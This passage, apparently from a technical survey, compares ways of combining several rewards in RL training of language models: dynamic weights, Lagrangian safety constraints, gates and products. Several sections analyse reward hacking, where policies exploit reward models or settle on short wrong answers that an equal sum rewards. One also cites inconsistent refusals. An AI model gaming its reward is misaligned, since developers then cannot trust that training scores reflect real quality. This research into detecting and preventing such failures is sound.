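No policy here beats another on both dimensions, so all three are on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes from which one dimension can improve only if another gets worse. But no fixed weights select B. If the weight on helpfulness is $w$, A scores $0.1+0.8w$ and C scores $0.9-0.8w$. These scores average 0.5, so at least one of them always beats B's 0.45. B lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line between A and C, and a weighted sum can't select any point in such a dent.

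*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit as its main theoretical argument for changing the weights. Language models choose their answers at random, which weakens the argument. A policy that behaved like A half the time and like C the other half would average 0.50 on both dimensions and beat B. If training could reach every such mixture, the front would have no dents. Lu and colleagues reply that the scores depend very irregularly on a network's parameters, so the policies that training finds may still leave dents in the front.

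Changing the weights during training doesn't guarantee an outcome like B either. If the weights eventually settle, training ends by maximizing an ordinary weighted sum, so any advantage over fixed weights has to come from the effects of earlier training.

### Some dimensions take longer to learn

The second reason has more direct evidence. When Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model only for short answers, it reached its best score at about step 165, but when they trained it only for clarity, it was still improving at step 240. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to call software tools. The reward for correct calls levelled off by about step 30, and the reward for correct format started to rise quickly only after that. In *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), format levelled off first, at around step 50, while the policy was still learning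 to give correct verdicts. A schedule therefore has to be based on measured progress, because the order can't be predicted from the type of reward.

He and colleagues add that a fixed weight keeps feeding noise into training after a reward has become nearly constant, especially under GDPO.

### Rewarding an extension of the front

Lu and colleagues propose two methods. The first leaves the developer's weights alone and multiplies the whole reward by a number that depends on whether the latest version of the policy has extended the front. To measure this, they use hypervolume, the size of the region of score combinations that at least one version so far has matched or beaten. With two dimensions, it is an area. If the best version so far scores 0.6 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity, the area is 0.30. A new version with 0.5 and 0.8 adds 0.15 to it. The multiplier for the next training step is

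$$m = 0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta HV)$$

where $\Delta HV$ is the added hypervolume. The new version in the example earns a multiplier of 0.72, and a version that adds nothing gets 0.5. Lu and colleagues kept this minimum because rewards of zero made answers longer and worse.

With GRPO, however, the multiplier should have almost no effect, because it is the same for every answer in the step and GRPO ignores the overall scale of rewards. The scale does matter for REINFORCE, an older algorithm, where the multiplier acts like a change in the learning rate. The table compares the two algorithms on competition mathematics. Each cell gives accuracy, answer length in tokens and a clarity score, averaged over the versions of the policy on the front:

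| Algorithm and emphasis of the weights | Fixed weights only | With the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy | 83.2%, 701, 0.96 | 85.0%, 619, 0.97 |
| GRPO, balanced | 83.2%, 687, 0.94 | 82.5%, 683, 0.96 |
| GRPO, efficiency | 83.7%, 650, 0.97 | 84.0%, 731, 0.97 |
| REINFORCE, accuracy | 78.9%, 837, 0.98 | 80.5%, 827, 0.99 |
| REINFORCE, balanced | 79.8%, 872, 0.99 | 78.8%, 837, 0.98 |
| REINFORCE, efficiency | 77.8%, 676, 0.99 | 79.0%, 618, 1.00 |

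The GRPO rows differ by up to 1.8 points of accuracy and 82 tokens, which is probably ordinary variation between training runs. The REINFORCE rows differ by no more than that, and their figures come from the fastest-converging of three runs for each setting. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that the multiplier helps.

### Following the gradients

The second method of Lu and colleagues does change the weights. For each dimension i, it calculates the gradient $g_i$, the direction in which a change in the network's parameters would raise that dimension's reward fastest. The update is

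$$I_i = g_i \cdot \sum_k g_k, \qquad w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\eta I_j/\mu}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ limits how fast the weights move. A dimension gains weight if its own gradient is large, meaning that there is still a lot to learn, or if improving it also improves the others.

The formula is derived by finding the weights that would most increase the unweighted sum of all the rewards at the next step. The method therefore treats one point on any dimension as worth one point on any other, which is a value judgement even though no developer made it. A dimension whose gradient conflicts with the rest loses weight. For example, if the gradients are (3, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for safety, their sum is (2, 1), so $I$ is 6 for helpfulness and −1 for safety. With $\eta/\mu$ at 0.1, a single update lowers safety's weight from 50%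 to 33%.

In the mathematics experiments, the three dimensions were accuracy, brevity and clarity, and the conflict between them was milder. The weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. With GRPO, the policy trained with adjusted weights solved 83.6% of the problems in 650 tokens on average, while policies trained with three sets of fixed weights solved between 83.0% and 83.6% in 831 to 861 tokens. With REINFORCE, adjusting the weights gave 80.2% in 1,202 tokens, compared with 76.4% in 1,375 for the best fixed weights. On average over three algorithms, training with adjusted weights reached its Pareto front about six steps sooner than training with fixed weights, out of roughly 70.

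The changing weights may have contributed little to the shorter answers under GRPO. In the hypervolume experiments, which used different training settings, fixed weights that emphasized efficiency reached 83.7% in 650 tokens (see the table above). Tuning the ordinary settings can apparently achieve as much as changing the weights did.

Adjusting the weights only selects among the trade-offs a model is capable of, so some conflicts between dimensions remain under any schedule. Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B consistently became less accurate when training shortened their answers, and neither of Lu and colleagues' methods helped much. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models lacked the capacity to improve both accuracy and brevity, or that earlier training had already taken them as far as they could go.

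### Weighting by relative spread

Calculating a separate gradient for every reward is expensive. Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), the method of He and colleagues, needs only the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each reward over the current batch of answers:

$$CV_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{CV_k}{\sum_j CV_j}$$

The ratio $CV_k$ is called the coefficient of variation. If correctness has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.09, its coefficient is 0.1. If format has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, its coefficient is 1, so format gets 91% of the weight. Developers can multiply these weights by their own importance weights.

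He and colleagues tested SAW on tool calling and on summaries of Reddit posts, and compared it with fixed equal weights and with the gradient method:

| Method | Tool calling, 1.5 billion parameters | Tool calling, 3 billion | Summaries (out of 20) | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed weights | 32.55% | 36.27% | 18.20 | – |
| GRPO, gradient method | 33.41% | 35.60% | 18.76 | 159–189% |
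| GRPO, SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% | 18.80 | 1–3% |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 33.82% | 35.58% | 18.80 | – |
| GDPO, gradient method | 33.93% | 36.43% | 18.94 | 159–188% |
| GDPO, SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% | 19.07 | 1–2% |

SAW improved on fixed weights in every comparison, but the gain for tool calling was 0.1 to 1.0 points. He et al. averaged the scores over four evaluations, which reduces noise in the scoring but not the variation between training runs. The same language model, with the same instructions, scored the summaries during training and in the final test, so the test could not show whether the policy had learned to exploit that model. The difference in training time is much clearer. The gradient method made each step 2.6 to 2.9 times as long with only two rewards, and each further reward would add another gradient.

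The coefficient of variation depends on where a scale starts. In the tool-calling test, correctness ran from −3 to 3, so He and colleagues had to shift it to make every value positive. A mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 give a coefficient of 0.25, but adding 3 to every score lowers it to 0.10. They acknowledge this limitation and note that reward models without a known minimum may need another solution. The formula also gives more weight to rewards that the policy almost never earns. For a yes-or-no reward, the coefficient is 1 if half the answers earn it and almost 10 if 1% do.

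### Weighting by distance from a target

Qian and colleagues let the developer set a target for each dimension. Their policy is itself a judge, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters that learns to write out a discussion among several imagined evaluators before giving a verdict. It has four rewards, for the correctness of the verdict, the quality of the discussion, efficiency and format. If $\rho_k$ is the target for dimension k and $\bar R_k$ is its current average, the gap is $\delta_k=\rho_k-\bar R_k$. Every five training steps, the rule calculates

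$$\tilde w_k = w_k(1+\alpha\,\delta_k), \qquad w_k \leftarrow 0.3\,w_k + 0.7\,\tilde w_k$$

with $\alpha$ at 0.5 when the average is below the target and at 0.1 when it is above. Before the second step, the rule limits $\tilde w_k$ to a set range, such as 3 to 10 for correctness.

Correctness started with a weight of 5 and a target of 0.95. If its average is 0.75, the gap is 0.20, $\tilde w$ is 5.5, and the new weight is 5.35. Format had a target of 0.99, so a perfect score gives a gap of −0.01 and lowers its weight only from 2 to 1.9986. Nearly all the change comes from raising the weights of dimensions the policy hasn't mastered, although the rule is described as easing off on those it has.

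Judges trained with the rule were more accurate on two benchmarks of answer pairs:

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 89.5% | 83.8% |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 90.0% | 85.6% |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 89.7% | 85.0% |
| GDPO, adaptive weights | 91.3% | 87.5% |

These gains, of 1.6 to 2.6 points, are larger than SAW's. With fixed weights, reinforcement learning barely improved RewardBench scores or lowered them. The rule uses averages that training already produces, so it should add little time, although Qian and colleagues didn't measure this.

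Better fixed weights might have worked as well as weights that change during training. A schedule that ends with most of the weight on correctness may succeed because correctness should have had more weight all along. One could test this by running the schedule once, averaging its weights over the run, and training a second policy with those averages as fixed weights. Neither Lu and colleagues nor He and colleagues included this comparison.

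### A limit on harm

A target for each dimension is similar to a constraint, a requirement the policy has to meet while it maximizes something else. Constraints suit safety better than progress-based schedules do, because the weight on safety should depend on whether answers are safe enough, not on how fast they are improving.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced this approach to language-model training. They trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a second model $C$, called a cost model, for harm. Comparisons alone don't give a limit a fixed zero, so people also labelled each answer as safe or harmful, and the cost model learned to give harmful answers positive scores and safe ones negative scores. The training problem is

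$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

where $d$ is a safety margin. The policy trains on a combined reward of $(R-\lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$. The number $\lambda$, known as a Lagrange multiplier, is the weight on harm, and it changes as follows:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar C + d)$$

Here $\bar C$ is a moving average of the cost. In the last of three rounds of training, $d$ was 3, $\alpha$ was 0.04 and $\lambda$ started at 1. If the average cost is −1, the policy exceeds the limit of −3 by 2. The logarithm of $\lambda$ then rises from 0 to 0.08, and $\lambda$ becomes 1.083. The reward for an answer with a helpfulness score of 4 and a cost of 1 falls from 1.50 to 1.40. If the average cost had been −5, $\lambda$ would have fallen to 0.92, and helpfulness would have counted for more.

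Training started from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Human labelers judged 53.1% of its answers harmful at the start and 2.5% after the three rounds, and people also rated the final model much more helpful. These improvements can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because from the second round on, the researchers also collected new prompts that had led the previous version to give harmful answers.

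A more direct test compared the changing multiplier with seven fixed values from 0.01 to 100. Values of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one dimension at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF on both dimensions when GPT-4 judged the answers. In theory, some fixed $\lambda$ should do just as well, because the best policy under the limit would also be the best policy for that $\lambda$. This holds if a policy can assign any probability to any answer and at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare. In practice, the update is useful because it searches for this value during a single run. It also lets developers state how much harm they will accept, which is easier to discuss than an exchange rate between points of helpfulness and points of cost.

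The limit applies only to the average cost of the answers. Dai and colleagues first set a limit on the cost of every answer, but replaced it because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that each answer meets it. With no safety margin, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 meet the average limit exactly. The margin $d$ lowers the risk of such high-cost answers but doesn't remove it. The limit also applies to the cost model's scores, not to harm itself. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.8% of test answers as safe or harmful.

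### Stopping before a reward becomes misleading

Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) used constraints to limit overoptimization. They ran experiments to find the score at which each reward model stops tracking true quality, and used that score as a threshold that the reward should not pass during training. In a simple version, each update changes the weight on reward $k$ by $\alpha(\theta_k-\bar R_k)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\theta_k$ is the threshold and $\bar R_k$ is the average reward. If the threshold is 2.0, the average is 2.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, a weight of 0.40 falls to 0.35. If the average stays too high for long enough, the weight becomes negative, and training pushes the score back down.

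Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested the method with a single reward model at each of three sizes and used a larger model as the measure of true quality. The constraint held the reward near its threshold as designed, but true quality kept changing, so the threshold no longer marked the point where quality was highest.

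Another measurement from the same experiments suggests why. The researchers checked whether each of the policy's answers contained any word choice that would be foreign to the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with the larger model 75.9% of the time on answers without such word choices, but only 58.1% of the time on answers with them, which became more common as training went on. A policy can therefore keep the same score while replacing good answers with ones that the reward model overrates. Fresh labels on the current policy's answers would detect this, but a limit on the score wouldn't.

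### A fixed penalty

Dai, Chen and colleagues also found that the multiplier made training unstable. The update rule in Safe RLHF shows how this can happen. $\lambda$ appears on the right-hand side, so it grows faster as it gets larger. If the policy in the worked example kept exceeding the limit by 2, $\lambda$ would be 4 after 10 updates and 62 after 14. A policy normally responds before then, but with a delay, so $\lambda$ may be far too high by the time harm is back under the limit, making the policy overcautious until $\lambda$ comes down.

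Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, avoid the problem by fixing the penalty in advance and applying it only to the excess over the limit:

$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\max(\mathbb{E}[C]-d,\,0)$$

In this formula, $d$ is the highest average cost allowed. A short argument shows that the optimal policy can't exceed the limit by much. A policy that meets the limit pays no penalty. To beat it, a policy that exceeds the limit must gain more in reward than it loses in penalty, and the gain can't be larger than the whole range of the rewards. The excess is therefore at most that range divided by $\lambda$. If rewards run from −5 to 5 and the developer will tolerate an excess of 0.1, a $\lambda$ of 100 is enough. (The theorem in the paper uses the largest absolute reward, here 5, in place of the range. That is too small by a factor of two when rewards can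 be negative.)

The guarantee applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find. A large penalty can also make training abrupt, because it applies in full just above the limit and not at all just below. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate $\lambda$, smaller than the theorem would require for a tight limit. Like Safe RLHF, the method controls only average harm.

Human evaluators preferred the resulting model to existing alternatives in about 60% of comparisons, both for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The second change in the method, a new cost model that learns only from labels of safe and harmful, may have contributed as much to this result as the first. Pandit and colleagues show that comparisons can outweigh such labels when a cost model learns from both. Five safe answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels, and every comparison raises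 the cost of the slightly less safe answer. In one of their examples, Safe RLHF's cost model rated a harmless remark about lock-picking as unsafe.

### An optimistic update

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, keep the changing multiplier but change how it is updated. They begin with a simple game in which one player changes $x$ to raise the product $xy$ and the other changes $y$ to lower it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. But if each player takes small steps based on the other's current position, they circle the solution and slowly drift away from it. With a step size of 0.1, players who start at a distance of 1 from the solution are 1.64 away after 100 steps. The policy and the multiplier can circle their solution in the same way. Existing theory guarantees only that the average over all steps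 approaches the solution, but developers release the last version of the policy, not an average of all versions.

The remedy is for each side to respond to a prediction of the other's next position. One round has four steps:

1. Predict the next policy, using the multiplier predicted in the previous round.
2. Predict the next multiplier, using the policy predicted in the previous round.
3. Go back to the actual policy and update it, using the predicted multiplier.
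4. Go back to the actual multiplier and update it, using the predicted policy.

In the game, this rule brings the players to within 0.61 of the solution after 100 steps, and they keep getting closer. Li, Ju and Shroff proved that the last version of the policy converges to the best one the limits allow. The proof assumes that some policy stays strictly within every limit, that rewards are bounded, and that the policy can take any form. For an actual neural network, they proved only that the policy converges to a neighbourhood of the best one, whose size depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. The method also updates the policy twice per round, which would add considerably to the computation needed to train a large model.

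### Lagging or merely noisy

Every schedule that favours lagging dimensions has trouble with a reward that lags because its scores are unreliable. Suppose a clarity judge gives scores unrelated to clarity, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and training can't raise this mean. Accuracy has reached a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. SAW would give the clarity judge 82% of the weight. Qian and colleagues' rule, with a clarity target of 0.85, would nearly double the judge's weight within 30 training steps. The gradient method has a similar weakness, because noise makes estimated gradients longer on average and the method gives longer gradients more weight.

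Weighting by accuracy would instead reduce this judge's influence. Developers should therefore check that a dimension's scores still agree with trusted labels before a schedule raises its weight. An upper bound on each weight, like the one Qian and colleagues use, limits the damage from unreliable scores.

Schedules also require more choices than fixed weights. For four dimensions, fixed weights require four numbers, while the rule of Qian and colleagues requires 16: four starting weights, four targets, two pairs of bounds and four settings for the speed of adjustment. The targets influence the final weights, so choosing them is also a value judgment, though a less obvious one. If a policy can never reach a target, the rule raises the corresponding weight to its maximum.

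### Combining policies instead of rewards

A developer can avoid a moving target altogether by training a separate policy for each dimension and combining the policies afterwards. The exponential formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty makes this possible. If $\pi_k$ is the optimal policy for dimension k alone, and the weights sum to one, the optimal policy for the weighted sum of rewards is

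$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_k}$$

Suppose there are only two possible answers, one detailed and one cautious. The helpfulness policy gives the detailed answer 80% of the time and the safety policy gives it 10% of the time. The combined policy gives the detailed answer 40% of the time with equal weights, and 66% of the time with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness. Changing the weights requires no new training, so different users could have different weights.

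The formula is exact only for complete answers. Language models write one token at a time, and multiplying their token probabilities in this way gives only an approximation. It also requires running every policy on every answer. *Rewarded Soups* (2023) averages the parameters of the trained networks so that only one model has to run, but the formula no longer guarantees the result.

Lu and colleagues object that merging policies with fixed weights has the same weakness as adding rewards with fixed weights. A more practical danger is that each policy trains against only one reward. The helpfulness policy is never penalized for harm, and it can learn to exploit its reward model as freely as any policy trained on a single reward. The merged policy then inherits whatever it has learned.

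## Giving one dimension priority through gates, products and thresholds

In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for a complete lack of safety, whether the weights are fixed or change during training. Developers who don't want to allow that trade have to combine the scores differently. Suppose four answers to a prompt have these scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Equal sum | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Product | Safety strictly first | Safety of at least 0.8, then helpfulness |
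|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 3rd | rejected |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 2nd | 1st |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 1st | 2nd |
| D | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 4th | rejected |

The equal sum selects B, which is fairly helpful and quite safe. Weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety select D, the unsafe answer. The product selects B, because D's safety score of zero makes its product zero despite its perfect helpfulness. Putting safety strictly first selects C, which is perfectly safe and almost useless. The last rule rejects A and D for falling below a safety threshold of 0.8, then selects B, the more helpful of the remaining two.

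These results depend on the settings. A weight of 0.65 on helpfulness selects B, 0.70 selects A, and 0.80 selects D. A safety threshold of 0.2 selects A, and one of 0.95 selects C. Setting a threshold is therefore as much a value judgement as setting a weight. But people can make that judgement by reading answers that score near the threshold and deciding whether they are acceptable.

### How each rule trades one score for another

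Under the product, raising one score increases the reward in proportion to the other score. Raising A's helpfulness by 0.1 adds 0.03 to its reward, while raising its safety by 0.1 adds 0.09, so training gains more from improving the weaker score. But the product gives neither dimension priority, since scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give the same reward in either order. Multiplying a score by a constant weight doesn't change this, because it scales every answer's reward equally. An exponent can give safety priority. If the reward is helpfulness times safety squared, C beats A by 0.10 to 0.08.

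Products also need scores with a meaningful zero, which standardized scores lack. An answer one standard deviation below average on both dimensions would get (−1) × (−1) = 1, the same as an answer one standard deviation above average on both.

Strict ordering uses helpfulness only to break ties in safety. Exact ties are rare when scores have many decimal places, so helpfulness would hardly ever matter. If the developer rounds the safety score $s$ to the nearest tenth, the weighted sum $11s + h$, where $h$ is the helpfulness score, gives the same ranking as strict ordering. Each step of safety is then worth 1.1 points, which is more than the whole range of helpfulness.

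A threshold can also take the form of a single reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } s \ge 0.8 \\ s-1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

B and C get 0.6 and 0.1, while A and D get −0.7 and −1.0. Every answer that meets the threshold gets a higher reward than every answer that doesn't. Below the threshold, safer answers still get higher rewards, so the policy can improve even when none of its answers pass.

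### Choosing the reward by type of prompt

The reward in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of open language models, switches between the scores of a helpfulness model and a safety model:

$$R = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the prompt is safety-related or } s < 0.15 \\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

On an ordinary prompt, this rule selects A from the four answers because A's safety score of 0.3 is above the threshold. On a safety-related prompt, it selects C. The rule doesn't guarantee that safe answers beat unsafe ones, because an answer with a safety score of 0.14 receives a reward of 0.14 on an ordinary prompt, more than C's 0.1.

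*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on a reasoning model, describes a simpler form of routing. Fixed rules check the answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems. Each general prompt belongs to either a helpfulness or a safety dataset, and only the corresponding reward model scores its answers. The helpfulness model evaluates only the final summary that the user sees, while the safety model also evaluates the reasoning before it.

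With GRPO, routing avoids the problem of putting the two reward models on a common scale. All the answers in a group respond to the same prompt, so the same model scores them and the algorithm never compares a helpfulness score with a safety score. (DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language, and the influence of that term does depend on the scale of the others.)

The drawback is that each prompt's reward ignores the other dimension. Among the four answers, D would score highest on a helpfulness prompt and C on a safety prompt. The reward does not penalize harmful answers to prompts in the helpfulness dataset, so the policy has to apply what it learned about harm from the safety prompts.

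A policy can still exploit whichever score routing selects. DeepSeek used general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final reinforcement learning stage, because longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking.

### Extra credit above a threshold

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALARM*, put overall quality first and a more specific quality second. One reward model gives an overall score $r_o$, and another gives a score $r_a$ for one aspect, such as factual accuracy. With a single aspect score per answer, and leaving out a weight on the overall score, the rule is

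$$R = \begin{cases} r_o & \text{if } r_o \le T \\ r_o + \sigma(r_a) & \text{if } r_o > T\end{cases}$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ makes the added amount positive, so answers above the threshold $T$ always receive a higher reward than those below it. For question answering, $T$ was 0.6, and about 30% of the starting policy's answers scored above it. An answer with an overall score of 0.5 receives a reward of 0.5 regardless of its accuracy. An answer with an overall score of 0.7 receives 0.97 if its accuracy score is −1 and 1.43 if it is 1.

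Lai and colleagues chose the aspect whose score disagreed least often with the overall score across pairs of answers. This was factual accuracy for question answering and grammar for translation. This method avoids conflicts between rewards, but it would tend to discard a safety score that often disagrees with the overall score, which is when a separate safety score is most needed.

Over three training runs on question answering, the threshold method averaged an overall score of 0.617 and a factual accuracy of 75.2%, compared with 0.598 and 73.8% for a plain sum of the two rewards. The reward models used in training produced these scores. When GPT-3.5 compared the answers, it preferred those from the threshold method 54.0% of the time, with a spread of 5.9 points between runs. For translation, it preferred the threshold method 52.0% of the time, with a spread of 3.1 points. Neither preference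 rate clearly separates the threshold from the sum.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a product to train GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, and a change of wording could mislead them. When Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, asked OpenAI's o3 model for technical details about igniting fireworks material, it gave a full answer to a neutrally worded request and refused a blunter request for the same information. The new method judges the answer instead of the apparent intent, with the reward

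$$r = h \times s$$

Safety is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for borderline cases. Helpfulness also ranges from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

This broad definition of helpfulness may matter as much as the multiplication. In response to a dangerous request, a complete answer might score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a product of 0. A partly unsafe answer with scores of 0.8 and 0.3 gets 0.24, which is more than the 0.10 for a bare refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1.0. But a refusal that suggests useful alternatives might score 0.7 and 1.0, giving the highest product, 0.70. If only direct help counted, this refusal would get no more than the bare one, and the partly unsafe answer would have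 the highest product.

In a controlled test, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with the older refusal training and one with the new method. Human raters compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% of the old version's. They found the new version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old version's in 30%, and the rest were ties. The share of answers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the new version.

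Automated graders also scored responses to about 9,000 prompts. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Bare refusals get the lowest score on this scale, so much of the gain probably came from explaining refusals and suggesting alternatives. On malicious prompts about illicit activities, the new version gave unsafe answers slightly more often, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe.

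The experiment tested more than the formula, because the new version also learned from examples of full answers, partial answers and refusals that offered alternatives. Yuan and colleagues didn't train a version on the sum of the same two scores, so the results don't show how much multiplying the scores contributed.

### Why an equal sum favours the easier reward

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when one reward is much easier to earn than another. Their model has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity. Each is either 0 or 1. The policy can use an easy strategy, a careful one, or a third that earns nothing:

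| Outcome | Easy strategy | Careful strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | $\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| Short only | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Correct only | 0 | $(1-\eta)\rho$ |
| Neither | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

Here $\eta$ is the chance of earning both rewards, and $\rho$ is the careful strategy's chance of a correct answer when it doesn't earn both. Let $f$ be the aggregation rule. If $f$ is symmetric, it pays the same for a correct long answer as for a wrong short one. The strategies earn both rewards equally often, so they differ only in the remaining cases, where the easy one always earns a reward and the careful one sometimes fails. The difference in expected reward is

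$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{easy}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{careful}}] = (1-\eta)(1-\rho)\big(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big)$$

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1, $\rho$ is 0.9, and $f$ averages the two rewards. The careful strategy is correct 91% of the time and the easy one 10% of the time, but the easy strategy gets the higher average reward, 0.55 compared with 0.505.

Li and colleagues proved that GRPO's average update then moves the policy entirely to the easy strategy, whatever its starting probabilities. In one calculation, the policy began with a 45% chance of the careful strategy and a 5% chance of the easy one. The probability of the careful strategy rose at first, then fell as the easy one took over. The proof also covers GRPO without division by the standard deviation, but not MO-GRPO. Calculations show that MO-GRPO's outcome can depend on $\eta$ and the starting policy.

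In one sense, the policy does what the developer asked, because an equal sum treats a short wrong answer as no worse than a long correct one. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the true goal. If the developer values correctness at $w_P$ and brevity at a smaller $w_A$, training leads to the wrong strategy whenever $\rho w_P > w_A$. This happens in the example above if $w_P = 0.9$ and $w_A = 0.1$.

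### Why a small weight may not be enough

One remedy is to give brevity less weight in the reward. Without normalization, the careful strategy gets a higher average reward whenever brevity's weight is less than $\rho$ times that of correctness. This is easy to arrange for a problem where $\rho$ is 0.9, but where $\rho$ is 0.05, brevity must have less than one twentieth the weight of correctness.

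GRPO makes matters worse on hard problems because dividing by the standard deviation cancels a small weight when every attempt in a group fails, as in Wang's household tasks. If none of eight answers is correct and two are short, the short ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the rest get −0.58, whether the weight on brevity is 0.1 or 0.001. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain no correct answer.

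Li and colleagues calculated how often small weights would work if no answer could earn both rewards. When the careful strategy succeeded at most 20% of the time, even a brevity weight one thousandth of the correctness weight led to the easy strategy. A small weight would have its effect again without the division by the standard deviation, but in the main experiments they tried this only with equal weights.

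### Finding a reward to trust

The paper's own method, trust-anchored gating, selects one reward as the anchor and lets the others count only when an answer earns the anchor reward. If it isn't obvious which reward should be the anchor, the method chooses one as follows:

1. Train a separate copy of the starting policy on each reward alone, for 300 steps.
2. Let each copy write answers to new prompts, and measure how unlikely those answers were under the starting policy.
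3. Choose the reward whose copy drifted least, then discard the copies and begin the main training from the starting policy.

With $\pi_0$ for the starting policy, $\pi_k$ for the copy trained on reward k, and $|y|$ for an answer's length in tokens, the drift is

$$D_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{KL}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi_0)\big]}{\mathbb{E}[|y|]}$$

The idea is that an exploitable reward pulls the policy toward behaviour it almost never showed before, such as a bare guess with no working. The direction of the KL divergence matters. Suppose 5% of a trained copy's answers use a trick that appeared in one in a million of the starting policy's answers. The divergence is at least 0.49 when measured on the copy's answers. If the copy otherwise behaves as before, the divergence is only about 0.05 when measured on the starting policy's answers, because they almost never contain the trick.

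For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the drift per token was 1.01 for correctness and 4.18 for brevity. The method selected correctness in every setting tested, but it would have selected brevity for this model if drift had been measured in the other direction.

Low drift doesn't prove that a reward is trustworthy. A reward that gave every answer the same score would cause no drift, so this method would make it the anchor. Li and colleagues also warn that a low-drift reward may not match the true goal. A developer who already knows that correctness matters most can skip this step and make correctness the anchor.

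### Making the other rewards conditional

With $R_*$ for the anchor reward and $\lambda_k$ for the weight on each other reward, the gate is

$$R = R_*\,\frac{1+\sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1+\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

If the anchor is correctness and brevity has a $\lambda$ of 1, a wrong answer earns 0 regardless of length. A long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct one earns 1. In the earlier example, the careful strategy still earns 0.505 on average, but the easy strategy now earns only 0.10. Li and colleagues proved that with correctness as the anchor, GRPO's average update leads to the careful strategy from any starting point and for any positive $\lambda$, provided $\rho$ is above zero and $\eta$ is below one.

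They tested the gate on difficult mathematics problems with two auxiliary rewards, one for answers under 200 tokens and one for negative final answers. The second imitates a faulty grader, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model on 1,498 new problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four answers was correct.

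| Training reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: average tokens | Negative answers: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

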